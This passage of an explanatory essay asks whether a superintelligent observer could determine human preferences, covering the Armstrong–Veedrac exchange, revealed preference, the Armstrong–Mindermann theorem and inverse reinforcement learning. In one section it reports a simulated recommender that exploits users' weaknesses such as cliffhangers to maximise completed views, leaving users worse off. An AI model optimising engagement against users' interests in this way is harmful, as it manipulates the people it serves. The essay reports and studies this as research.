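# Could a Superintelligent Observer Know What Humans Prefer? Behavioural, Functional and Felt Senses of Preference and Liking

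## What is the question, and where did it come from?

A preference is a ranking of one alternative above another, such as tea above coffee. Economists build models of markets out of preferences, doctors ask patients about theirs before choosing a treatment, and many moral philosophers think that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they prefer. They all treat preferences roughly like blood groups, as facts about a person that an outsider with enough information could find out.

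Not everyone accepts that. One way to examine the assumption is to imagine an outside observer, far more intelligent than any human, who can predict everything people do, knows every physical fact about their brains and understands consciousness. Would this observer find that people have definite preferences, or would it have to read preferences into them, much as stargazers read a plough into seven stars? The thought experiment grew out of an online discussion in 2019 between Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and a commenter who writes as Veedrac.

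### The exchange between Armstrong and Veedrac

Armstrong had been studying how a machine might learn what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, had proved that a person's behaviour fits many different pairings of goals with ways of pursuing them, including perverse pairings in which the person aims at bad outcomes and reliably fails to bring them about. In a 2019 blog post, *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong argued that the theorem matters outside mathematics, using clickbait as his example. Programmers who want to remove clickbait from a news feed have to label examples of it, and clickbait is roughly whatever a person is likely to click on but would not, in the end, want to see. The company's logs record clicks but not what people want to see, so the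 programmers rely on their own sense of what people want. Armstrong contrasted this with labelling photographs of dogs, where the labels can approximate a more or less objective definition.

Veedrac answered with the example of a chess computer. Its program scores the possible outcomes of a game, with wins scoring high, and picks the move that leads to the highest score. If the sign of every score is reversed and the program picks the lowest score instead, it plays the same chess, though on paper it now pursues defeat incompetently rather than victory competently. If the reversed program then runs on a machine whose engineers also swapped the convention for marking a number as negative, the two reversals cancel. The same wires light up in the same pattern as when the original program ran on an ordinary machine. Veedrac concluded that the contrast between "rational" and "anti-rational" belongs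 to our description of the computer, since there is no physical difference between the two cases.

Armstrong could agree with all of that, but Veedrac drew a different conclusion. If reward functions (the numbers that stand in for what an agent wants) exist only in the description, then they are the wrong thing to look for, and people have something better. Veedrac suggested, while warning that the idea was sketchy, that people avoid misery because it is bad, and that it is not bad merely because they avoid it. If so, good and bad states differ in themselves, whatever sign a theorist attaches to them, and a computer that understood what unhappiness is like could learn our preferences without assuming them. The reply was that the old puzzle remained, since people might be trying to avoid happiness and failing so thoroughly that they avoid misery instead. Veedrac answered that facts about conscious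 states may be very hard to learn but are still facts, so a programmer who supplies them is supplying knowledge, not an assumption that no learner could ever check. Veedrac also admitted that nothing said so far ruled out a species evolving to seek out its own worst feelings, and that there must be some reason why humans did not.

Armstrong and Veedrac also disagreed about simplicity. Armstrong argued that describing a person as competently pursuing the good is almost as simple as describing the same person as incompetently pursuing the bad, so we cannot choose between the descriptions by preferring the simpler one. Veedrac agreed about the descriptions but doubted that the same was true of the people themselves. A program that finds a way downhill on a height map is about as simple as one that finds a way uphill on the same map turned upside down. But a physical system that runs down a real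 mountain can be much simpler than one that climbs an inverted mountain. Veedrac guessed that good and bad experiences might produce a similar asymmetry in brains.

Starting from one of these comments, Armstrong (2019) argued in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a statement of the form "this agent has these preferences" is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose. He took the word "stance" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The purpose of Armstrong's preference stance is instead to work out what people want so that someone can give it to them. Humans adopt it towards one another instinctively, using their evolved empathy. Because nearly everyone's empathy gives similar answers, the answers feel like plain facts.

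The same instinct once led people to see an angry god behind the thunder. Armstrong pointed out that "Thor is angry" comes easily to a human brain but is a far more complicated hypothesis than electromagnetism for a mind without human empathy. A superintelligent machine that predicted human behaviour perfectly might therefore conclude that humans are fully rational, meaning that everything they do serves their goals perfectly, and Armstrong wrote that it "would not be wrong".

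Veedrac wrote in the comments under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that this was hard to believe. Veedrac said they prefer a happy and meaningful life to a life of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is factually mistaken. They compared the many rival reward functions to temperature scales. A scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and both kinds are about equally simple, but that doesn't make it a matter of interpretation whether a kettle is hotter than a fridge.

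Armstrong replied that "a generic outside observer" would not describe people as having any specific set of preferences in an objective sense. This did not trouble him much, because he thought it was enough that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which they can define to some extent through empathy and self-reflection. The practical task is then to get a machine to separate wants from mistakes in human behaviour as humans themselves would.

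In the next comment, the last in the thread, Veedrac asked about an outside observer who was superintelligent and had come to understand qualia, along with every other mystery of the mind. Would Armstrong still say that this observer would find no specific set of preferences, in the everyday meaning of the word? Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how bitter coffee tastes to the drinker or how unpleasant a toothache feels. Veedrac thought the answer was obvious, because in everyday use, to prefer something is to like it more than the alternatives, and liking is an emotional state that people really are in.

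### Three senses of "prefer"

The comparison with temperature is a good one, but it also shows what Veedrac left unexplained. Heat flows from the kettle to the fridge whether thermometer makers number their scales upwards or downwards, so "hotter" has a meaning that doesn't depend on any scale. Someone who thinks preferences are equally real should be able to say what in people corresponds to that flow. Philosophers and scientists have proposed three candidates, each matching a different sense of "prefer".

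Suppose Ruth prefers tea to coffee at breakfast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually treat the things a person ranks as states of the world, while economists usually treat them as bundles of goods, and in most applications the alternatives are mutually exclusive. So, strictly speaking, Ruth ranks something like drinking tea this morning against drinking coffee this morning, given that she cannot do both.

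In the behavioural sense, Ruth prefers tea to coffee if she chooses it over coffee, or would choose it. On a morning when the coffee has run out, she makes no choice between the two, but she still prefers tea if she would have chosen it had both been there. On this view, two people who would make the same choices in every situation have the same preferences, whatever goes on inside them.

In the functional sense, Ruth prefers tea if she has an inner state that plays a certain role. Together with her belief that the tea is in the blue pot, this state leads her to reach for the blue pot. If someone swaps the pots and tells her, it leads her to reach for the other one. It also makes her add tea to the shopping list and makes her disappointed when a hotel has none. The idea comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role: what brings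 it about, how it interacts with other states, and what it leads the person to do. A mousetrap is a mousetrap because it catches mice, whether it is made of wood or steel, and functionalists think of beliefs and desires in the same way. On this view, a human brain state and a physically different state in another creature could both be preferences for tea if they played the same role.

In the phenomenal sense, Ruth's preference is a difference in how she experiences tea and coffee, or is based on one. Tea tastes nicer to her, or the thought of tea appeals to her in a way that the thought of coffee does not. On the second view, a preference is an attitude and feelings are only its grounds. People also disagree about whether liking is a feeling at all.

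The three senses of preference usually agree, which is why one word is enough in ordinary speech. But suppose Ruth's doctor tells her to give up coffee. She now drinks tea every day and would choose it in any café, though coffee still tastes better to her. She prefers tea in the behavioural sense and coffee in the felt sense. Which one she prefers in the functional sense depends on whether we mean the inner state that makes her choose tea or the one that makes her envy someone drinking coffee at the next table.

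Some of the disagreement between Armstrong and Veedrac disappears once these senses are separated. Veedrac agreed that if "preferences" means a mathematical function that returns a number, then no such thing exists in the world to be discovered. Armstrong can hardly deny that people have preferences in the behavioural sense, since an observer who predicts all of Ruth's choices already knows that she will take the tea. But he does deny that anything beyond interpretation determines what her choices are aimed at and which of them are mistakes. Veedrac's own candidate, liking, is less definite than it sounds, because Veedrac described it as an "emotional state and internal stance", and an emotional state could be a feeling, a state with a causal role, or both.

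Veedrac's example compares happiness with pure agony, which is about as easy a comparison as there is. A fact about that one ranking would show that people have some preferences. But Armstrong had denied that they have a specific set of preferences, and such a set would also have to cover tea and coffee, and many harder cases.

### What "objective" can mean

Both sides put weight on the word "objective", and it can mean at least three things.

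In one sense, a fact is objective if it holds whatever anyone thinks or feels. Raibley (2013), in *Objectivity/Subjectivity of Values*, defines objective facts about value this way, so if knowledge is good whether or not anybody wants it, its goodness is objective. By this standard no preference is objective, because a preference is an attitude. This does not undermine Veedrac's view. Ruth's preference depends on her attitudes just as her height depends on her body, and her height is still a fact. The standard is also harder to apply than it looks. Raibley points out that if a theory of the good life counts as subjective whenever it makes the good life depend on psychological states, then the theory that only knowledge and the appreciation of beauty are good counts as subjective, even though a person's wants and likings make no difference on that theory.

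"Objective" can also mean independent of the interpreter, so that the right answer is the same whoever gives the description and for whatever purpose. The distances between the seven stars are objective in this sense, but whether the stars form a plough is not, and other people have seen a wagon or a ladle there. Armstrong denies that preferences are objective in this sense. On his view, "Ruth prefers tea" is like "those stars form a plough", except that nearly all humans agree on the interpretation. When he grants that people have preferences in a subjective sense, he means that creatures with human empathy, Ruth included, will interpret her in much the same way.

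Another question is whether anyone else can discover the fact. A fact might be definite, and not depend on any interpreter, even if only the person concerned can know it. How many times Ruth silently hummed a tune yesterday could be such a fact, if she told nobody and no instrument was recording her.

The philosopher John Searle (1998), in *How to study consciousness scientifically*, separated a question about knowledge from a question about existence. A claim is epistemically objective if people can establish whether it is true without relying on anyone's attitudes or tastes. This covers "Rembrandt was born in 1606" but not "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens". A thing is ontologically subjective if it exists only when a human or animal experiences it. Searle's example was a pain in his own lower back, which differs in this way from mountains and hydrogen atoms. Yet it is an objective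 fact, not a matter of opinion, that Searle has the pain.

"Tea is nicer than coffee" is a matter of opinion, like the ranking of the painters, but "Tea tastes nicer to Ruth than coffee does" is a claim about Ruth, and someone who denies it may be wrong, even though the taste exists only for her. Searle added that nobody can observe another person's experiences, but he did not think this put them beyond science, since nobody can observe electrons, black holes or the Big Bang either. His argument gives us a reason to try to find out how something tastes to someone else, but not yet a method for doing so.

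Armstrong claimed that several sets of preferences fit a person equally well and that which one is selected depends only on an interpreter's purposes. The back-pain example doesn't address this claim. Searle's distinction does give Veedrac a strong reply to anyone who argues that likings are not real facts because they are private and felt, but Armstrong did not argue that. The central question is whether having a preference is like having a pain or whether it depends on an interpreter, as belonging to a constellation does. Someone could accept everything Searle wrote about pain and still agree with Armstrong about preferences, on the grounds that ranking alternatives takes more than a feeling.

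### What the observer knows

Armstrong's machine, the one that could call humans fully rational without being wrong, had the world's video feeds, Wikipedia, the whole of social science and perfect predictions of behaviour. Veedrac's observer also understood qualia. These two observers know different things, and a verdict about one does not carry over to the other. The observer's knowledge can be raised in three steps:

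1. All behaviour. The observer knows each person's policy, the full rule for what that person does in every situation, including situations that never arise. It knows what Ruth would order in any café and what she would say if someone asked her why. A later post, *Learning human preferences*, uses the name "black-box" knowledge for this, since one could have it without ever looking inside the person.
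2. All physical facts. The observer also knows every cell, connection and chemical signal in Ruth's brain and body, and how each affects the others.
3. All facts of experience. The observer also knows what each of Ruth's states feels like to her, such as how coffee tastes to her and how that differs from the way it tastes to her brother.

Superior intelligence does not add a fourth step. A more intelligent observer can draw more conclusions from the same facts, and draw them faster, but it can't answer a question that those facts don't settle. None of the steps includes a list of what people prefer, because including one would assume that Veedrac is right. The observer has to infer people's preferences from the facts it has, and it may fail.

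Philosophers disagree about whether the third step adds anything to the second. A functionalist about experience thinks that once the observer understands the whole causal organisation of Ruth's brain, there is no further fact about how coffee tastes to her. Others think two brains could share all their causal roles and still differ in how things feel. Searle denied that scientists could set qualia aside and explain the rest of consciousness, because he thought conscious states are wholly qualitative and that without qualia there would be nothing left to explain.

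Veedrac's question avoids this dispute by assuming that the observer has understood qualia "through pure analysis". It is doubtful that anyone could understand them that way, but the assumption lets us ask whether an observer who knew how tea and coffee taste to Ruth, and everything else about her, would thereby know which she prefers.

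## Could complete knowledge of behaviour show what people want?

At the first step, the observer knows what each person would do in every situation but has never looked inside anyone's head. One tradition in economics, the theory of revealed preference, holds that this is enough to know what people prefer. Paul Samuelson began it in 1938 because he wanted to describe how consumers respond to prices without assuming anything about their pleasure or satisfaction. If Ruth buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, her purchase reveals a preference for tea. If she buys coffee the next day, though she could have afforded tea and nothing else has changed, her choices are inconsistent and reveal no ranking of the two.

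When a person's choices don't clash, the method gives one definite answer. Suppose Ruth could be offered any menu of drinks, including any menu of just two. Suppose also that if she ever picks one drink when another is available, she never picks the other when the first is available. Then exactly one ranking of the drinks reproduces all her choices. An economist who sees only a few of her purchases has to guess at the rest, but the observer knows what she would choose from every menu. It can therefore write the ranking down if her choices are stable enough to pass this test.

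### Is preferring just choosing?

*The Case for Mindless Economics*, by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2008), is a bold modern defence of the tradition. They argue that an economist who writes that Ruth maximises her utility is only restating that her choices are consistent. In their view, this implies nothing about what happens in her brain, so brain scans can't refute the economist's model.

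Mentalists disagree, because they hold that a preference is a state of mind that helps cause choices. Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, argued that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so a choice alone can't reveal a preference. If someone has swapped the tea and coffee pots without telling her, Ruth pours herself coffee even though she prefers tea. Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2016), in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*, compared preferences to electrons. Scientists believe in electrons because theories that include them explain instrument readings, and Dietrich and List thought economists have the same kind of reason to believe that preferences are real states of mind.

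Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) accepts the mentalists' point that a theorist has to mention Ruth's beliefs to describe the options as Ruth sees them. With the pots swapped, Ruth chose what she took to be tea. But Thoma argues that once theorists have described the options this way, they can still define Ruth's preference as what she chooses.

Thoma's version handles the swapped pots and gives the observer a definite answer about Ruth. If "preference" means only a compact summary of what people choose, then complete knowledge of behaviour would show what people want. But on this definition, nobody can ever choose against their own preferences. A person who clicks on a headline and regrets it a minute later still preferred to click.

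For some purposes, that is too much to give up. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes a simulated system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Each video has five features that appeal to what the user enjoys and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. Tastes and weaknesses vary between users. A system that was given both, and designed only to get videos watched to the end, succeeded about 77 per cent of the time. Its users scored about −2.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 they would have scored by doing something else. When the system always picked the video closest to the user's tastes, only 46 per cent were watched to the end, but users scored about +3.

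Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas that produce these numbers, and they built the division between tastes and weaknesses into the model. So the simulation shows how much can depend on the division, but it can't show that an observer would find one in real people. A revealed-preference theorist who watched the simulated users would count the cliffhangers among the things they prefer.

### Planners and rewards

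Telling wants from mistakes requires separating what a person wants from how they act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made this split precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a later version of the paper behind Armstrong's exchange with Veedrac. In their model, a person moves through a world of states and takes one of a finite number of actions in each. The policy, π, gives the action the person takes in each state. The reward function, R, gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all of the person's good sense, laziness, bias and confusion. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

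Armstrong and Mindermann assumed an observer that knows the policy π and the surrounding world perfectly. Such an observer can learn nothing more by watching, because it can already predict everything it would see. They then proved that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and returns π for every reward function.

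Ruling out planners is almost as hard. Behaviour excludes a planner only if no reward function would lead that planner to produce π.

A small example shows what this permits. Every evening someone offers Sam chocolate or spinach, and Sam always takes the chocolate. At least four descriptions fit:

| Description of Sam | How Sam chooses | Reward for chocolate | Reward for spinach | What a helper should serve |
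|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks chocolate | Takes the food with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Chocolate |
| Hates chocolate and chooses perversely | Takes the food with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Spinach |
| Has a reflex and no goal | Takes chocolate whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Wants spinach but is impulsive | Takes the sweeter food | 0 | 1 | Spinach |

All four explanations predict that Sam will choose chocolate every evening, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching what Sam chooses. Most people would still take the seeker and the impulsive spinach-lover seriously and laugh at the other two.

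The seeker, the perverse chooser and the reflex are simple examples of three constructions that work for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call the resulting planner–reward pairs degenerate. The obedient pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy prescribes, and 0 for every other action, with a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A person described this way wants only to do what they do, and always succeeds. The perverse pair reverses the sign of every reward and uses a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reflex pair has a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that returns the policy whatever the reward. In symbols, the three pairs are (p_g, R_π), (−p_g, −R_π) and (p_π, 0).

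Some ambiguities of this sort don't matter. If we add 5 to all of Sam's rewards, or double them, the ranking stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear when the observer sees the person in new surroundings. If Sam always walks through the left-hand door, and both chocolate and a television are behind it, an observer can find out which one attracts Sam by moving the television. But new surroundings can't settle how to split Sam's policy into planner and reward, because the policy already covers what Sam would do in them, and each proposed split fits the whole policy.

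Suppose a helper has to act on Sam's behalf. The helper's regret is how much less reward Sam gets than the best possible conduct would have brought. Armstrong and Mindermann used a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had studied machines that receive corrupted information about their rewards. According to the theorem, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Since every reward function fits Sam's behaviour, knowing the behaviour doesn't rule that one out.

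In Sam's case, rewards run from −1 to 1, so a helper can lose at most 2, by serving a food worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A helper who always serves chocolate risks this loss, and so does one who always serves spinach. If the foods are worth −1 and 1, a helper who tosses a coin gets 0 on average and so loses 1, half the maximum.

The general bound has the same source. For any reward function, the helper's regret is the gap between the best possible result and the result it achieves. Negating the reward function makes the worst result the best, so the helper's regret becomes the gap between its result and the original worst. The two regrets always add up to the full distance from worst to best, so at least one of them is half that distance or more.

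Armstrong and Mindermann presented their result as a case of David Hume's claim that no one can derive what ought to be from what is. Their proof shows less than this comparison suggests. "Sam wants spinach" describes what Sam wants, not what ought to happen. The theorem also covers only what follows from behaviour, and facts about Sam's brain and experience are part of what is too.

They also gave a more modest version in terms of probability. To work out how likely Sam's choices would be if Sam wanted spinach, an observer has to consider each planner Sam might have, find out what it would do with a desire for spinach, and weight the result by that planner's probability, which the observer can't get from Sam's behaviour.

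### Does the simplest description win?

Scientists often face rival theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. One could hope that this principle would rule out the reflex and the perverse chooser, which sound contrived.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple an object is by the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it. A million sevens in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million digits from a fair lottery almost certainly have high complexity because no program can do much better than list them. An observer using this measure would look for the pair of planner and reward function with the shortest program among those that fit the person's behaviour.

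Unfortunately, the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as a pair that fits Ruth can be. Any pair that fits her contains her policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But anyone who has the policy can turn it into a degenerate pair with a line or two of extra code. The obedient pair, for example, needs one instruction to return 1 if the action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, and another to pick the action with the highest number.

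The perverse trick also works on sensible pairs, such as the planner and reward function we would intuitively give Ruth (the intended pair). If we reverse her rewards and the planner's response to them, as Veedrac did with the chess program, the new pair fits her behaviour equally well and is about as short, but under it she hates everything she wanted under the intended pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved outright that any reward function fits any policy and that the degenerate pairs fit. They proved the claims about length only for what they call a reasonable programming language. Lengths depend on the language, and someone could design one in which the single character "0" prints the intended pair while every other pair needs a very long program. For any two languages, the lengths they assign to an object differ by at most a fixed amount, but there is no limit on how large that amount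 can be for different pairs of languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann count a language as reasonable if short programs can carry out a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing the signs of both. Ordinary programming languages easily meet this condition. How to define a reasonable language in general is an old open problem, so a critic could reject the condition. The critic would then have to defend a language in which reversing a sign takes a long program.

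Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining claim, which they present as a conjecture, is that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human judgements about who is biased, and by how much, are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The intended pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also give different accounts of their own values depending on the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that a description of what someone really wants contains information about whoever gives the description, and that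 this information isn't in the behaviour of the person described. They added that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method for centuries without finding one.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. One could penalise descriptions that take a long time to compute, since the obedient pair looks slow to run. Its greedy planner has to run the policy once for every possible action. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the reflex pair avoids this penalty. The obedient and perverse pairs avoid it too if planners can read a reward function's code, because the planner can then detect that the reward function is built from the policy and run the policy only once. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but a pair that uses the reflex in half of all situations and obedience in the other half would meet that requirement.

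### A comparison with physics

A critic can accept everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved and still think that the simplest pair is the right one. Nobody has shown that there is a shorter way to generate Ruth's behaviour than running her actual planner on her actual goals. If there isn't, the shortest program for her policy already contains the intended pair, and any compact version of the obedient pair or the reflex pair would have to be built from that pair and would be slightly longer. The evidence for the conjecture doesn't exclude this. Human biases are complicated, but so is human behaviour, and a complicated pair may still be the shortest way to generate it.

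The critic can also object that the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would make Occam's razor useless in physics, which hardly anyone believes. Physicists explain the history of the universe with initial conditions and laws that turn those conditions into everything that happens later. Someone could propose instead that there were no initial conditions and only one law, which is that this exact history occurs. This proposal corresponds to the reflex pair. Or they could put the whole history into the initial conditions and add a law that does nothing, which corresponds to the obedient pair. Both proposals fit all the data, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning both are nearly as simple as the simplest physics.

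One reply is that if we only want to predict, it doesn't matter how we divide the history of the universe into laws and conditions, or Ruth's behaviour into planner and reward. But *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* aims to find out what would satisfy people, and a helper with that aim discards the planner and acts on the reward function alone. If the division is wrong, the helper does harm, even though the planner and reward function together predict Ruth's behaviour perfectly.

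The critic can fairly reply that physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions, because they use the division to work out what would have happened if the conditions had been different. If the only law were that this exact history occurs, the same history would follow from any initial conditions, which is absurd. But the observer already knows what Ruth would do in every situation, including those that never arise. A physicist who knew as much about every possible universe would no longer need to separate laws from conditions, whereas the helper would still need to separate Ruth's goals from her mistakes.

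Another argument concerns program length. The intended pair implies both what Ruth does and how far each of her choices falls short of what she wants. The degenerate pairs contain almost no information about that shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann noted that it is zero everywhere for the obedient pair and the reflex pair, and the same at every step for the perverse pair. A program that yields both Ruth's behaviour and a detailed account of her mistakes would probably be longer than one that yields her behaviour alone.

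This expectation is reasonable but not decisive. It is wrong if a short program can compute the mistakes from the behaviour, or if the shortest program for the behaviour already derives it from her goals and her way of pursuing them, as the critic suspects. Nobody has found such a program, which counts somewhat against the critic, but nobody has searched all the short programs either.

The conjecture therefore remains unproven, but the critic's objection does much less damage to the result about reversed signs. Even if the intended pair is the shortest of all, its negative is only a few symbols longer, and which of the two is shorter can depend on whether a language makes it slightly easier to write "choose the highest" or "choose the lowest". Extra minus signs are harmless in physics because they cancel before anyone makes a prediction, but Ruth's helper extracts the reward function before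 they cancel.

The critic's hypothesis also assumes that people have something like a reward function in their heads and try to maximise it. Brains may not work like that. The shortest program for Ruth's behaviour could have dozens of interacting parts, with no obvious line between those that set her goals and those that pursue them. Someone would then have to decide which parts count as what she wants, and finding the shortest program would not settle that.

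### Is a reward function like a temperature scale?

Veedrac's comparison with temperature is a better reply to the result about reversed signs. A thermometer whose numbers fall as things get hotter, combined with a law that heat flows from lower numbers to higher ones, makes the same predictions as the usual thermometer and law. The two combinations are related just as the intended pair and its negative are, yet the kettle is still hotter than the fridge. So having two equally simple notations doesn't show that there is no fact to describe, and Armstrong needs a further reason to conclude that there is no fact about preferences.

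He has one, because the reward functions that fit a person differ in more than direction. Thermometers may use different scales, even reversed ones, but each gives the same reading to things at the same temperature, and all of them place the same things between the same others. No such relation holds across all the reward functions that fit Sam. The reflex description gives chocolate and spinach the same number, while the seeker description gives them different numbers. If Sam chose among a hundred foods, some fitting reward function would rank them in alphabetical order. These functions therefore don't measure one quantity in different units.

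The comparison also requires something in people that corresponds to the flow of heat. A helper trying to give Sam what Sam wants will serve chocolate or spinach depending on which description the helper adopts, so we would need a fact about Sam that doesn't depend on the description. Sam's behaviour can't be that fact, since all the descriptions agree about it.

The temperature analogy shows that a fact about preference could exist even though many reward functions fit the same behaviour. But anyone who relies on the analogy still has to look for that fact somewhere other than in behaviour. Veedrac could accept this without conceding much, since they looked for it in how people feel.

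### Learning what people want with the help of assumptions

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. If neither observation nor simplicity can supply these judgements, people must be relying on something else, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Armstrong thinks humans share many of these assumptions because they share a capacity for empathy. Gorman and Armstrong gave an example that hardly anyone would bother to state: if someone is red in the face and shouting insults at you, they are probably angry, and this is not a good thing. They also point out that the planner and the reward function together determine the policy, but many pairs give the same policy. Knowing the policy therefore leaves some uncertainty about the pair, and an assumption has to supply the missing information.

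The usual assumption is that people are rational, perhaps with some random noise. This can work well when people are rational enough, as drivers are when choosing routes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed methods from economics and machine learning that infer people's rewards from a series of choices. The largest published application they knew of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

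Even perfect rationality doesn't make the answer unique. Rawat and Rust described a decision-maker by their rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much they discount the future. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, 10 numbers are enough to specify how likely the decision-maker is to take each action in each state, but specifying the rewards, beliefs and discounting behind those probabilities takes 211. Many combinations of the three must therefore produce the same behaviour.

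One of them is closely related to the obedient pair. In it, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. In the standard model of noisy choice, someone with these rewards behaves exactly as the real person does, and has no reason to care about the future because every state is worth the same to them. But the rewards can be badly wrong as soon as the consequences of actions change.

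More observation helps with this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing a rational agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences is enough to determine its rewards up to a constant. The observer in the thought experiment knows what Ruth would do in every environment. If it also knew what she believes and how much she discounts the future, and could assume that she is rational, it could work out what she wants from her behaviour. But it has no justification for assuming that she is rational.

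One can also assume what people want and infer their biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a method for inferring what drivers fail to pay attention to. The researchers simulated drivers with 215 combinations of three attentional habits, placed them in traffic scenes recorded on real roads, and reliably recovered the habits from 80 drives each. They supplied the method with the drivers' goals, and left inferring goals and habits together for future work.

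In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn an agent's rewards together with its planner, the process that turns those rewards into behaviour. One of their methods trained a neural network on examples of behaviour for which the experimenters knew the rewards. The network learned how a certain kind of agent plans, and the method then used it to infer the rewards behind new behaviour. Another method needed no such examples. It started with a near-rational planner and adjusted it to fit what the agent did. Armstrong and Mindermann welcomed this work as a promising first attempt. It doesn't contradict their theorem, because known rewards and near-rationality are both assumptions that behaviour alone can't justify.

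In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extended the use of known rewards by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. On the simulated grid worlds that Shah's team had used, the network came close to the best possible score for every type of biased agent. In other tests, a simulated robot arm had to reach for a goal or move an object to it. Some of the demonstrations were systematically wrong, and in the most extreme version the arm reached for the point exactly opposite the goal. In another test, the arm gestured towards where an object should go without picking it up. From these gestures alone, the system inferred rewards that trained an arm to close about 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for an arm trained on the true rewards.

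A simulated arm that always reaches for the opposite of its goal closely resembles the perverse chooser. The network could infer the arm's goal because the training data included many such arms, each labelled with its true goal. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with enough examples and a good enough network, the method gets as close to the true rewards as the behaviour allows, provided that the new behaviour comes from the same kind of agent as the examples. The experimenters knew the arms' goals because they had chosen them. An observer who wanted to use the method on Ruth would need many examples of people whose true wants it already knew, and would have to know that Ruth was relevantly like them.

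An observer can also intervene instead of asking for labelled examples. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated gambler who starts without knowing how often each of several slot machines pays and gradually learns which to play. Suppose the gambler notices every win but remembers half of all losses as wins. A machine that pays 60 per cent of the time then seems to pay 80 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that this gambler plays exactly like an unbiased gambler whose machines really pay at the inflated rates. An observer who sees which machines the two gamblers play, but not what the machines pay, can only guess which gambler is biased.

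Interference can reveal some biases. In another version, the gambler has a confirmation bias and explains away a machine's losses more readily the more they trust it. If an experimenter forces a favourite machine to lose many times in a row, an unbiased gambler will eventually leave it, while a biased gambler who trusts it enough will probably stay. Biechy and colleagues gave a formula for how long the losing streak has to be. The test can fail for a fixed bias. A gambler who overlooks some wins but never mistakes a loss for a win sees the forced losses just as an unbiased gambler would.

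The observer wouldn't need to rig any machines, because it already knows what the gambler would do after every possible losing streak. But the experiment separates biased from unbiased gamblers only if we assume that both are trying to win. After the same losing streak, someone who wanted to lose but reliably chose the machines that seemed most likely to pay would make the same choices as someone who wanted to win.

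## Would a full physical description of a person settle it?

At the second step, the observer knows every physical fact about people's brains as well as all their behaviour. In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) asked what such knowledge would settle. He imagined that we know everything physical about a man called Karl, down to the masses and charges of his particles, but nothing about his mind. From these physical facts, we have to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

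Lewis was asking, of Karl's beliefs and wants, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He introduced a "mighty knower", who starts with all the physics, only to dramatise this question, not to advise on how to study a real person. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe or want. On this assumption, if the physical facts leave some of Karl's wants open, those wants are indeterminate, and there is no hidden fact for a cleverer observer to find.

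### The principles that connect brains to wants

A list of particles doesn't include desires, so the observer needs something to connect the two. Lewis thought that our everyday understanding of people does this. It consists of platitudes, such as that people reach for what they want and usually believe what they see. He drew six principles from it. Four mainly concern language. One of these is that a finite set of rules should generate the meanings of Karl's sentences. To find out what Karl wants, the observer would rely mostly on the other two, rationalisation and charity.

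According to the principle of rationalisation, we should credit Karl with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, the beliefs and desires we credit him with should make raising it a good idea. Lewis made this precise with decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. The action Karl takes should have the highest expected utility of all those he could take, or tie for the highest. To calculate an action's expected utility, we multiply the desirability of each possible outcome by how likely Karl thinks it is if he acts that way, and add up the results.

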